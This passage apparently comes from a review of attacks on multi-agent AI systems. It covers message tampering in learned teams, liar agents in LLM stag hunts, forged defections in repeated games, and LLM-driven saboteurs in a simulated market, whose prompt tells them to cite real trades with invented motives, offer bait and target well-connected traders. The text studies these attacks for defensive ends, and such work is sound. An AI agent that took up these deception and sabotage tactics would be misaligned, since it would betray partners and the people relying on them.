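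The newcomer's influence may depend on how it communicates. These agents add or average incoming messages without recording who sent them, so they can't learn to distrust a particular agent. They probably learned to discount a pattern in the numbers instead. An honest newcomer that used the team's usual code might influence the others at once, but one whose messages resembled the liar's would not. Behaving honestly wouldn't help it, because the team would need more training to change its response.

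### Repairing suspicious messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2022, first released in 2021), Xue, Qiu and colleagues looked for a defence that keeps a suspected agent in the team. Their attacker takes over one agent and alters only its messages. The other agents don't know which teammate to suspect.

The attack worked against three communication methods. In a game where predators must cooperate to catch prey, the team's score fell by 40% in one version and 33% in another. In an easy traffic game, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

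The defence is a filter with two parts. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second network replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of what an honest agent would have sent. The researchers also trained the second network to leave honest messages unchanged, so a false alarm should do little harm, since the message gets through almost intact and the sender stays in the team. With the filter, the success rate in the easy traffic game recovered to 96.4%.

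When the researchers kept the filter fixed and trained the attacker against it, the predators' score fell again, by about 30% and 20%. So they trained attackers and defenders against each other in turn, adding each new strategy to a collection that the other side had to handle. Averaged over such attackers, the resulting defence beat a filter trained in the ordinary way in all six main comparisons, but only by about 2% to 11%. The detector also learned from messages the researchers had correctly labelled as malicious or honest, and real-world teams would rarely have such labels.

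### More honest voices

Adding honest agents is another way to reduce the effect of a lying agent's messages. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed this with simulated self-driving cars that share processed sensor data to detect other vehicles. One car alters the data it sends, with changes too small to notice. The table gives detection accuracy, from 0 to 100, for two ways of combining the cars' messages.

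| Cars, including one attacker | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

With more honest cars, the attacker's message makes up a smaller part of the average, but the benefit depends on the proportion of attackers. When three of the six cars attacked together, accuracy under averaging fell to 35.1. An attacker who can add fake cars can therefore undo the benefit of adding real ones, and a team that excludes newcomers for fear of fakes also loses that benefit.

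Taking the median, or middle value, limits the influence of an extreme message but discards useful information from honest cars. With six cars, it loses 2.2 points when there is no attack and gains 10.1 when there is one. On these figures, the median is worth using if an attack is under way more than about 18% of the time.

Training can avoid most of this loss if the designers know what attack to expect. Tu and colleagues trained a system of four cars on messages from one attacker. It then scored 90.0 under that attack and 90.1 without it, slightly better than the original system. Against three attackers, its score fell to 75.3. A system trained against three attackers scored 88.5 against them and lost only 0.4 points when there was no attack.

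### Picking the weakest link

These experiments don't show how much damage a more selective attacker could do. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that knows everything about the agents' neural networks and has to decide whose messages to change, which ones, and when.

Standen and colleagues' method scores each incoming message by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect an agent's choice of action, then selects the messages with the highest scores. The victim is the agent whose selected messages have the largest total score, and the attacker attacks only when that total passes a set threshold. The changes are also designed to push the agent toward actions it rates as bad, because many ways of changing an action do no harm.

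The timing of attacks mattered in a game with up to 20 cars at four road junctions. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per run. One older timing rule changed the victim's action every time it attacked, but collisions rose only to about 0.17. The new method attacked in roughly half of all steps and caused 18 collisions. When attacks came in about three quarters of steps, however, another older rule caused more collisions than the new method, 22 compared with 14 or 15.

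Choosing messages by score did about as well as choosing at random, or better, in 29 of 30 combinations of game, communication method and attack rate. The complete method improved on earlier attacks in half of them.

The attacks' effect depended heavily on how the agents communicated. In the game with 20 cars, the high collision figures came from agents that shared everything they observed. Agents that had learned a code of four possible messages never averaged more than 0.67 collisions under any attack. In a navigation game, some attacks improved the team's score, which means the agents had not learned to play very well.

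Selective attacks are a problem for any defence that judges agents by their record. For example, an attacker that attacks only at a few critical moments would stay far below A-Trust's limit of 80% flagged messages.

The agents in these tests had no defences. Standen and colleagues suggest that teams with a fixed set of messages replace any message outside the set with the nearest valid one. This would remove small changes without casting suspicion on anyone. However, an attacker could still swap one valid message for another, and the agents could communicate only what their designers or training had provided for.

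## False promises and forged betrayals that make honest agents defect

An attacker can make honest agents expect betrayal either by breaking a promise or by forging evidence that an honest partner broke one.

### One liar in a stag hunt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* tests broken promises in a stag hunt between four agents, each running on a different language model. In every round, each agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag gave each agent a payoff of 10 if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always gave 3. A game lasted five rounds, and the agents could see the words, choices and payoffs from earlier rounds.

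The liar was a short script assigned to a randomly chosen seat. It always broadcast "stag". In most versions it then always hunted hare, but in one it did so only half the time. The researchers ran 20 games of each version. The table shows the percentage of honest agents that hunted stag in each round. The models were Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old by now.

| Liars in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
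|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One, always hunts hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The whole group succeeded in 77% of rounds without a liar and in none with a constant liar. The rules guarantee that zero, so the honest agents' choices are more informative. They detected the betrayal after one round, and hunting hare was then their best option, but many still hunted stag. With one constant liar, half of their choices over the five rounds were for stag, and they averaged 1.5 points a round when hunting hare would have earned them 3.

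In every game they played as honest agents, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. Llama did so in 3 of 13 games and Qwen in 2 of 15. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points a round, while Llama and Qwen averaged 0.45. In the last round of one game, a Qwen agent noted that another player had hunted hare every time, but it took the group's friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

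An honest agent that stops cooperating can also look like a second liar. In one game, the Mixtral agent broadcast "commit" in round two but then hunted hare because of the liar's earlier betrayal. From then on, the other agents' records showed two players who had broken their commitments.

The researchers repeated the test with other models and with groups of two to six. Mixtral gave up permanently in every game, while Qwen usually persisted. GPT-4o was less predictable, giving up in all 27 games in groups of four but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. A model's reaction in one group may therefore be a poor guide to its reaction in another.

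In 8 of 13 games with one set of partners, GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round, before any partner had betrayed it. In one of these games, it reasoned that the others had capitalized "stag" differently, which might indicate uncertainty. An attacker on the channel could presumably exploit this by changing only the capitalization of messages.

### When distrust costs more than the betrayals

Honest agents are right to distrust a constant liar, but the liar that hunted hare only half the time produced more misplaced distrust. If the three honest agents had always hunted stag, the hunt would have succeeded in half the rounds and earned them 5 points each on average, well above the 3 they could get from hares. Instead, the group succeeded in 12% of rounds. The liar's absences lowered the honest agents' attainable average from 10 points to 5, and their own withdrawals lowered their actual average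 to 2.37.

Their behavior was partly excusable, because the game lasted only five rounds and nobody can estimate a partner's reliability well from one or two. The liar also did poorly, averaging 2.64, less than it would have earned by hunting hare every time. This strategy therefore suits an attacker that cares more about its partners' losses than its own score.

### Telling agents that messages are hidden

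Cooperation also collapsed in some groups without a liar. The researchers limited whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the hub agent saw every agent's word and the others saw only the hub's. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

| Words each agent could see | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
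|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70 | 100 |
| Neighbours' (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Hub's (star) | 0 | 80 |

The researchers conclude that agents withdraw because they know that messages are hidden, since missing the messages did little harm by itself. But the informed and uninformed agents' instructions also differed in other ways. The informed agents were told to consider what unseen players might have said and were asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The uninformed agents didn't know how many players there were. The question alone probably had little effect, because informed agents who could see every message were asked it too, and they succeeded almost as often as agents in the ordinary game. But it may have mattered more when messages were hidden.

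A few sentences in the instructions ended cooperation among honest agents. Adding a liar at the edge of the star made no visible difference. Honest agents hunted stag 28% of the time with the liar and 24% without it. With the liar at the hub, the figure fell to 13%.

A designer could keep agents cooperating by not telling them what they cannot see. But the uninformed agents also saw none of the hidden players' past choices, so they would have struggled to work out who had betrayed them.

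### How much confidence a group needs

The payoffs in this experiment favoured cooperation. Stag was worth 10 and hare 3, so stag was the better choice if an agent saw more than a 30% chance that all three others would also choose it. If the agent treated their choices as independent, it needed about 67% confidence in each.

Many joint projects offer less. Suppose success is worth 4, failure 0 and playing safe 3. An agent should then join only if it is more than 75% sure that everyone else will cooperate. If it judges four other agents independently, it needs about 93% confidence in each (the fourth root of 0.75). With nine others, it needs about 97%.

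An attacker can stop such a group by adding a little doubt. In a group of ten where every agent is 98% confident in each of the others, each agent estimates the chance that all nine others cooperate at 0.98⁹, or 83%, and the project goes ahead. If the attacker lowers one agent's confidence in one colleague to 88%, that agent's estimate falls just below the 75% threshold and it plays safe. The other nine then get nothing, and they see in the record that a partner let them down.

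Each agent needs less confidence in the others if the agents tend to succeed or fail together, as copies of one model might. A group can also keep a spare member, though it has to support that member even when nobody is missing. If the project needs only three of the four others, the confidence required in each falls from 93% to about 76%, and the group can carry on without a known liar.

### A provocation from a known enemy

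In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström show why knowing a troublemaker's motives may not keep agents safe from it. In their model of political conflict, two players each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action. A third party, which openly wants one of them to be aggressive, can only send a public message.

Suppose that a player loses 2 by being aggressive, gains 1 by striking a peaceful opponent, and loses 4 by staying peaceful against an aggressive one. The player prefers peace if the opponent is peaceful (0 against −1) and aggression if the opponent is aggressive (−2 against −4). It should turn aggressive once it believes the chance that its opponent will be aggressive is above one third. The message can therefore make both players aggressive even if neither believes it, as long as each expects the other to react to it.

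In the solution to Baliga and Sjöström's model, the provocateur knows one player's true preferences and sends the message only when that player is easily frightened. The opponent then very probably turns aggressive, so the player's fear is justified. Silence doesn't help either, because the opponent infers from it that the player is not the easily frightened type, who would have been peaceful if left alone. Both players would be better off without the provocateur.

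The players can also both ignore the provocateur, in which case neither gains by reacting. But a player that expects its opponent to react can't safely ignore the message. Developers could give their agents a shared rule to disregard public alarms from certain sources, but the agents would then miss any true alarms from those sources. In games where the best reply to aggression is to back down, a provocateur cannot influence the players.

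### Two forged defections in a repeated game

In a repeated game, one forged defection is enough to make an unforgiving player defect permanently. Tit-for-tat, a milder rule, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The table uses the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to show how an attacker can defeat tit-for-tat.

| Round | A plays | B plays | Points for A and B | Attacker's action |
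|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | Makes A's move look like defection to B |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | None |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | None |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | Makes A's move look like defection to B |
| 5 onwards | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | None |

After the first forgery, the players take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Without further interference, this would continue indefinitely. Exactly one player cooperates in each of these rounds, so forging that player's move as a defection makes both defect in the next. They then keep copying each other's defections and earn 1 point each a round, although neither would have defected first.

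Random errors do less damage than deliberate attacks, but *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily rare errors drastically reduce tit-for-tat's performance. If errors turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, and average 2.25 points per round in the long run. Some of those errors restart cooperation. An attacker has no reason to cause that kind of error, so its victims stay in mutual defection and get 1 point per round.

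### What forgiveness buys and costs

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. In generous tit-for-tat, a player reciprocates cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. Frozen Evolution, a site on evolutionary biology, puts the forgiveness rate at 30% and credits the strategy to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992).

The forgiveness rate should be about one third because of the payoffs. A player that cheats once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next if its partner retaliates. If the partner retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is also 2, so cheating gains nothing. If the partner forgave more often, the player would gain by cheating occasionally.

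If both players forgive one defection in three, a forged betrayal leads to retaliation with probability 2/3, to counter-retaliation with probability 4/9, and so on. The expected number of retaliatory moves is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. Each lowers the pair's combined score by one point, because a lone defection produces 5 points in total instead of 6. The pair therefore loses two points on average from the forgery, whereas with plain tit-for-tat it would lose a point in every later round. An attacker that wants lasting damage has to keep forging betrayals and risk getting caught each time.

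A constant defector can exploit a generous partner, earning ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 1, or about 2.33 a round, compared with 1 against plain tit-for-tat. Cooperating would earn it 3, so a self-interested agent still has no reason to defect. But the generous player earns only 0.67 a round against a constant defector, less than the 1 it would get by retaliating every time.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with contrition and Pavlov. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts its punishment and doesn't retaliate, while a Pavlov player switches moves after a low payoff. They found that generosity was highly effective among players that had not adapted to errors, that contrition was even more effective among players that had, and that Pavlov was not robust.

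The table shows how some of these rules handle a single forgery when both players follow the same rule, and how much each rule gives a constant defector after the first round.

| Rule | After one forged defection | Constant defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never forgive | Mutual defection for good | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation for good | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliatory moves on average, then cooperation | 2.33 |
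| Pavlov | Two bad rounds, then cooperation | 3 |

Contrition works less well against forgery than against honest mistakes. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, where the player can see that it defected. If an attacker falsifies a player's move, the player believes it cooperated, so its partner's retaliation looks unprovoked. A shared log of moves would show the player the forged defection, but the player would have to accept punishment for something it had not done. Signed moves would be fairer because the partner could reject the forgery.

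Generosity may also work only when certain other players are present. Discover magazine reports that the nice players in Nowak and Sigmund's work needed the help of harsher ones, which later disappeared. Among people, generosity may do more than compensate for errors. Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* that it communicates trust, which partners need when one of them has seemed less cooperative than intended.

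### How language models respond to betrayal

Early language models could be unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, so a single forged defection would have been enough to end its cooperation.

Newer language models also retaliate, and in *CoopEval* (2026) they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they cooperated more with agents that had no history than with agents that had just cooperated.

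An agent can sometimes restore cooperation after an apparent betrayal by making a conciliatory move. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which each agent chose a quantity, and a high quantity cut into the other's profit. The experimenters forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625, and its partner retaliated by choosing 5. In the next round they forced the first agent down to 2.5, and the partner returned to 3.75. This was a single demonstration, and the repair depended on the apparent offender making the conciliatory move. After a forged betrayal, that agent doesn't know it has anything to apologise for.

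Retaliation can also distort how a model sees its partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested a small reasoning model in 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, cutting off its reasoning after each sentence to check what kind of partner it thought it faced. As mutual defections piled up, the model more often mistook a tit-for-tat partner for a constant defector, and it then defected more. By the end of its reasoning, it misidentified this partner in almost half of all rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

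Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model had defected first. The model could not always have avoided the mistake, because it saw only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector have identical records. Two forged defections would produce the same record between honest players, and by then the forgeries would be outside the ten-round window.

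A player in this position can test its partner by cooperating twice. With the usual payoffs, the player loses 2 points if the partner always defects. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the player loses 1 point and then gains 2 in every round that follows. With ten such rounds, the test is worth trying if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 10%.

A longer memory would keep the forgeries in view, but it may make forgiveness harder. In *The Memory Curse*, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds and 21% when it could see the last 80. The researchers then gave five models an 80-round history of a trust game, with 78 of the rounds replaced by invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. An attacker who can edit an agent's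 memory could presumably reduce cooperation by inserting invented defections, although the researchers did not test this.

They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With an 80-round memory, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 50% to almost 100% in a game about contributing to a common good. But it was playing with copies of itself, and an agent that always cooperates would let a constant defector score 5 points every round.

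### An attacker that waits

An attacker may gain more by waiting before it breaks cooperation. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an attacker whose reward is the gap between what the players could earn by cooperating and what they earn after the attacker breaks their cooperation. The attacker collects this reward only once, so it has a reason to wait if cooperation is becoming more valuable and can still be broken later.

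In the model, each player values its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0.

- If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 + 4*w* and defecting is worth 5. Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is 0.25 or more.
- If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*. Defection is at least as good when *w* is 0.67 or less.

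When *w* is between 0.25 and 0.67, each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Hirota calls this range the fragile cooperation band. Within it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a kind of stag hunt. At *w* = 0.5, for example, a player should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above one third. Below the band, only mutual defection is stable, and above it, only mutual cooperation is.

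With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no value of *w* makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection stable. Cooperation is stable only if *w* is at least 0.67, and defection only if *w* is at most 0.25. Repeated play can still make both outcomes stable in that game, but for a different reason.

In Hirota's example, the attacker can keep *w* at 0.5, inside the band, at a cost of 0.1 per period. Otherwise *w* drifts up to 0.75, above the band. Breaking cooperation costs 0.2 inside the band and 0.4 at 0.75, because there the attacker first has to make the players care less about each other. The payoff from mutual cooperation starts at 4 each and will at some point rise to 4.5, which increases the attacker's gross reward from 4 to 5.

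Future rewards count for 5% less with each period of delay. If the rise has a 75% chance of coming in any given period, the attacker pays to keep cooperation fragile and attacks when the rise comes. If the chance is one in three, the attacker doesn't pay, lets the players grow closer and attacks later, when there is more to destroy. In both cases, waiting earns more than an immediate attack, which would earn 3.8 after costs.

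Hirota offers a theory without data and presents the attacker as an ideal type. Prolonged fragility alone would not reveal such an attacker, because a social media platform that profits from quarrels could have a similar effect without wanting anyone to fail. Hirota also assumes that the attacker can influence how much the players value each other's payoffs, and that cooperation never recovers once it breaks. Still, the theory gives a reason why a group with a long peaceful record may not be safe.

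Developers might respond by building agents that care enough about their partners to stay above the band. At *w* = 0.75, however, an agent would cooperate even with a partner it knew would defect. It would get nothing and the defector would get 5, but it would value that outcome at 3.75 and mutual defection at only 3.5.

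## Saboteurs in a simulated marketplace

In a market, unlike in most of the games so far, an honest agent can avoid a cheat and keep trading with everyone else. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* adds saboteurs to such a market. Their only aim is to lower the honest traders' welfare, and in their strongest attack they tried to turn good trading partners against each other.

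### How the market works

Eighteen honest agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods. Each agent makes one good, losing 1 point for each unit it makes, and earns 3 points for every unit it consumes of the other two. A one-for-one swap therefore leaves both sides 2 points better off. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, so an agent loses part of what it made if a trade falls through. Agents can trade and message privately only with their neighbours in a network, but they can also post public messages.

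An agent betrays a trading partner by taking its goods and sending nothing in return. In a one-for-one swap, the victim loses the point it spent producing its unit, while the betrayer gains 3 points and keeps its own unit to trade again.

Every round, each agent sees a summary of all its past dealings with each partner, and details of the last five rounds. The simulation writes this private record, so a saboteur can't add false complaints to it, as it could to a shared reputation score. The experimenters also mention a public ledger of trades, but the standard prompt doesn't show one, so the honest agents probably relied mostly on their own records.

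In one version of the market, agents can also use a mediator, a neutral part of the program that carries out trades for free. Before trading starts, each agent proposes rules for the mediator. The agents then vote, approving as many proposals as they like, and the winning rules apply to everyone. For each trade, both parties decide separately whether to delegate it:

- If both delegate, the mediator swaps the goods simultaneously and neither side can cheat.
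- If only one delegates, the outcome depends on the rules. A protective rule cancels the trade. Under forced settlement, the mediator hands over the delegating agent's goods, and the other side can still cheat.
- If neither delegates, they trade directly at their own risk.

The procedure comes from *CoopEval*, which tested it without saboteurs on six models and four social dilemmas. Mediation achieved about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% when the agents had no such help. Binding contracts achieved 80%.

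### Eight versions of the market

The experimenters first compared eight versions of the market, using saboteurs that followed a simple script and always cheated. Four joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, when they made up 16 of the 34 participants. The table shows the average cumulative points per honest agent.

| Version | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
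|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Shared reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court that hears complaints, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

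Honest agents earned 29% more with a mediator than with messages alone. They used the mediator for 58% of trades, and the experimenters report no betrayals in the other 42%. The experimenters also stress that welfare under mediation rose in every phase, even as saboteurs arrived. But they had no 200-round run without saboteurs for comparison, so welfare may have risen just because the honest agents were getting better at trading.

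The market also held up fairly well without a mediator. With messages alone, honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, even though almost half the participants were cheats by then. The honest agents' private records are the most likely explanation, but no run removed them to test this.

Honest agents did worst when they could punish each other, even before there were any saboteurs. In the first 50 rounds, they earned 41% less when they could pay to punish each other than with messages alone, and 35% less with a court. The experimenters say agents avoided paying for punishments and complaints, but unused penalties shouldn't lower earnings this much. Honest agents may have punished one another, or traded less for fear of being punished.

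Contracts did poorly here, despite their success in *CoopEval*. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone. Signing took several steps, and many agents saw the penalty clause as a risk to themselves.

All these figures come from a single run of each version, so they don't show how much of any difference is due to chance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which simulates sellers who misrepresent their goods, notes that such studies usually include few runs because the models are expensive to use.

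### Six versions of the attack

The experimenters then attacked the market that had the mediator, using saboteurs that could talk. The simulation still handled their production and trading and made them cheat whenever a trade settled. A language model, again DeepSeek-V3, controlled only their messages and their proposals and votes on the mediator's rules. The experimenters rewrote the model's prompt after each attempt.

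| Saboteurs | Points per honest agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cheats | 1556 | |
| Version 1: basic instructions to sabotage | 1773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2: general lies | 1489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3: lies tied to real events | 1452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4: lies aimed at the best-connected traders | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5: lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6: real trades with invented motives, plus bait | 1350 | −13.3% |

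In version 6, a saboteur might remind a trader of a swap that a regular partner had honoured, then add that the partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. The trader could confirm the swap but had no way to check the claim about prices. The saboteurs also made attractive offers so that honest agents would waste goods and attention on trades that would fail.

In rounds 51 to 100, with only four saboteurs in the market, trades between honest agents fell 29%, from 1,912 to 1,367. The drop suggests that the attack damaged trust, since both sides of each lost trade were honest, but the saboteurs' bait offers may have caused part of it. The experimenters never tested the saboteurs' private messages without the bait. The saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages and made 766 bait offers. Their prompt allowed at most one bait offer per round, and only in the first five rounds after they arrived,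 or 80 in total. Most of the bait must therefore have come from the saboteurs' automatic trading, or from a model that did not follow its instructions.

Version 1 was meant to do harm, but the honest agents' welfare rose by 14%. The experimenters suggest that the clumsy saboteurs were useful as extra trading partners. The rise could also be due to chance, in which case the 13% fall under version 6 could be too, so a single run of each version can prove little.

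If version 6 did cause the loss, its effect was larger than the headline figure, which also covers the 50 rounds before any saboteur arrived. Assuming those rounds went as they did with the scripted cheats, honest agents lost about 17% in the other 150.

The experimenters conclude that an attack can weaken mediation but not defeat it. They call a mechanism robust if honest agents' total welfare stays positive under the strongest attack. They also say a market with the mechanism should be compared with one that has no mechanism and faces the same attack, but they didn't run that comparison for version 6. Positive welfare alone is a weak test, since even paid punishment passed it against the scripted cheats.

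### Lessons in the strongest prompt

The prompt for version 6 gives the saboteurs lessons the experimenters had learned from earlier attempts. One lesson is that honest agents believe their own trading records over anything a saboteur says, so a lie has to cite real rounds, partners and goods. The results support this only weakly. Lies tied to real events did just 2.4 percentage points more damage than general ones, and versions 4 and 5 did less damage than either.

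Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much models rely on records. The honest agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* checked gossip against their own experience, but *Epistemic Context Learning* found that small models mostly ignored their peers' history. The researchers trained the models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, then swapped the peers' behaviour for the final question. A model that trusted the record should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer. Instead, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on coding questions rose from 86.5% to 89.2% when it could see the peers' reasoning. It was judging the current messages, which would help a persuasive saboteur. However, the test used questions with correct answers, and a trader that has just lost goods may pay more attention to the record.

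The market's rules also made records unusually informative. A saboteur that always cheats exposes itself in its first direct trade, and these saboteurs couldn't trade honestly for 50 rounds before attacking. Their prompt includes an instruction to use trading tricks early, because nobody will commit goods to a known cheat. This fits the experimenters' observation that welfare dipped after each group arrived and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds.

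The prompt also warns that saboteurs who repeat each other's phrases reveal that they are working together. This is plausible, but the study reports no measurement of it. Version 6 changed several other things besides varying the wording, so its result doesn't show whether the variety helped. Either way, an attacker can easily have a language model reword a message, as Microsoft's red team did with its three fake auditors.

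Finally, the prompt tells saboteurs to target the honest agents with the most trading partners. The results don't support this advice, since honest agents lost less under version 4, which introduced it, than under version 3.

### What it costs to rely on experience

An agent that believes only its own records can identify a saboteur only after being cheated by it. If all 18 honest agents had dealt directly with all 16 saboteurs, they would have been cheated 288 times before each could identify every saboteur. If they had believed each victim's warning, 16 times would have been enough. The actual number was presumably much lower than 288, because agents could trade only with neighbours and could use the mediator.

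Experience is most useful when agents meet repeatedly, as neighbours in this market do. In one game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, no two agents met more than once. Without gossip, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 never cooperated in that game. With gossip, they cooperated 94% of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 100% in its reasoning mode. Ignoring what others said would have protected these agents from smears, but they would not have cooperated at all.

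A compromise is to believe a report only if it is close to one's own experience. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2008) studies this rule for wireless devices that relay each other's data. Suppose a partner behaves well 90% of the time, an agent scores it from 0 to 1, and a liar always reports 0. If the agent believes only reports within 0.3 of its own score, it believes the liar only once its score for the partner has fallen to 0.3 or below.

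If a share *p* of the agent's information comes from its own dealings and it believes every lie, its score settles at 0.9*p*. When that is above 0.3, the score rises out of the range in which the agent believes the liar, and the lies have no lasting effect. The liar must therefore supply at least two thirds of the agent's information to keep the score down.

The same rule also blocks true warnings. Suppose the partner starts cheating every time, and each new observation cuts the weight of older ones by a tenth. After three betrayals, the agent's score for the partner is 0.66, so it stops trading if its cut-off is 0.7. Even then, it would reject a warning, because its score is well above 0.3. To accept one before the third betrayal, it would have to believe reports up to about 0.73 away from its own score. A liar could then keep an honest partner's score down by supplying only about a fifth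 of the information.

Every newcomer in the marketplace study was a saboteur, so the study can't measure the harm done by suspicion of strangers. The honest agents learned to avoid newcomers or trade with them through the mediator, and they lost nothing by it. In a real market, the same caution would make honest newcomers lose business. A mediator with a protective rule should help them, because a trader can delegate a swap with a stranger to it at little risk. If the stranger refuses to delegate too, the trader loses only time and spoiled goods.

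### The mediator as a target

The more agents depend on a mediator, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it. The prompt for version 6 instructs saboteurs to propose and vote for forced settlement, which would make the mediator harm the agents it is meant to protect. But the agents voted in round 1, and the first saboteurs arrived in round 51. Unless there were later votes, the saboteurs could not change the rules, so the study doesn't test this attack.

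A vote in the last phase would have been risky. If all 16 saboteurs approved forced settlement, at least 17 of the 18 honest agents would have had to approve the same protective proposal to be sure of defeating it. In most of the games in *CoopEval*, at least one proposed mediator won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, but only two or three agents were voting. Setting the rules before newcomers arrive avoids the problem, but it also denies honest newcomers a say.

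The simulated mediator also has an easy job, because it only swaps goods that the program can count. If one agent pays another for a report or software, someone has to judge whether the work is good enough. In *SoK*, a review of security in commerce between AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that holds the payment until a third agent has evaluated the work. They warn that a provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it, and that an attacker could flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities. Their review mostly analyzes possible threats rather than documenting actual attacks.

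A corrupt evaluator could approve bad work or reject good work. Rejecting good work would serve an attack on trust, because the buyer would see an honest supplier fail an apparently neutral inspection. Mao and colleagues suggest choosing a committee of evaluators at random and making each put up a deposit that it loses for misconduct. A committee would make small jobs slower and more expensive, and a deposit would keep out honest evaluators who can't afford it.

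## Reaching agreement when some agents may be malicious

A group of agents that has to act together needs one decision that all its honest members accept, whereas an agent that is only trading can leave a dishonest partner for another. If several agents are moving a customer database to a new server, and half move their part at noon and half at midnight, customers will find records missing in between. An attacker inside the group can cause this by telling members different things, or can keep them arguing until the deadline has passed.

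### Why three parties cannot cope with one traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport posed the problem of how computers can agree on a clock time or a sensor reading when some of them may be faulty. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, which gave Byzantine agents their name.

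In the story, a commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can send each other messages. Every message arrives unchanged, and its receiver knows who sent it. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they carry out the order that the commander sent.

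With three generals and one possible traitor, no solution exists. The table shows what Lieutenant 1 hears in two situations.

| Situation | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2's report of its own order |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | "Attack" | "Retreat" (a lie) |
| The commander is the traitor | "Attack" | "Retreat" (the truth) |

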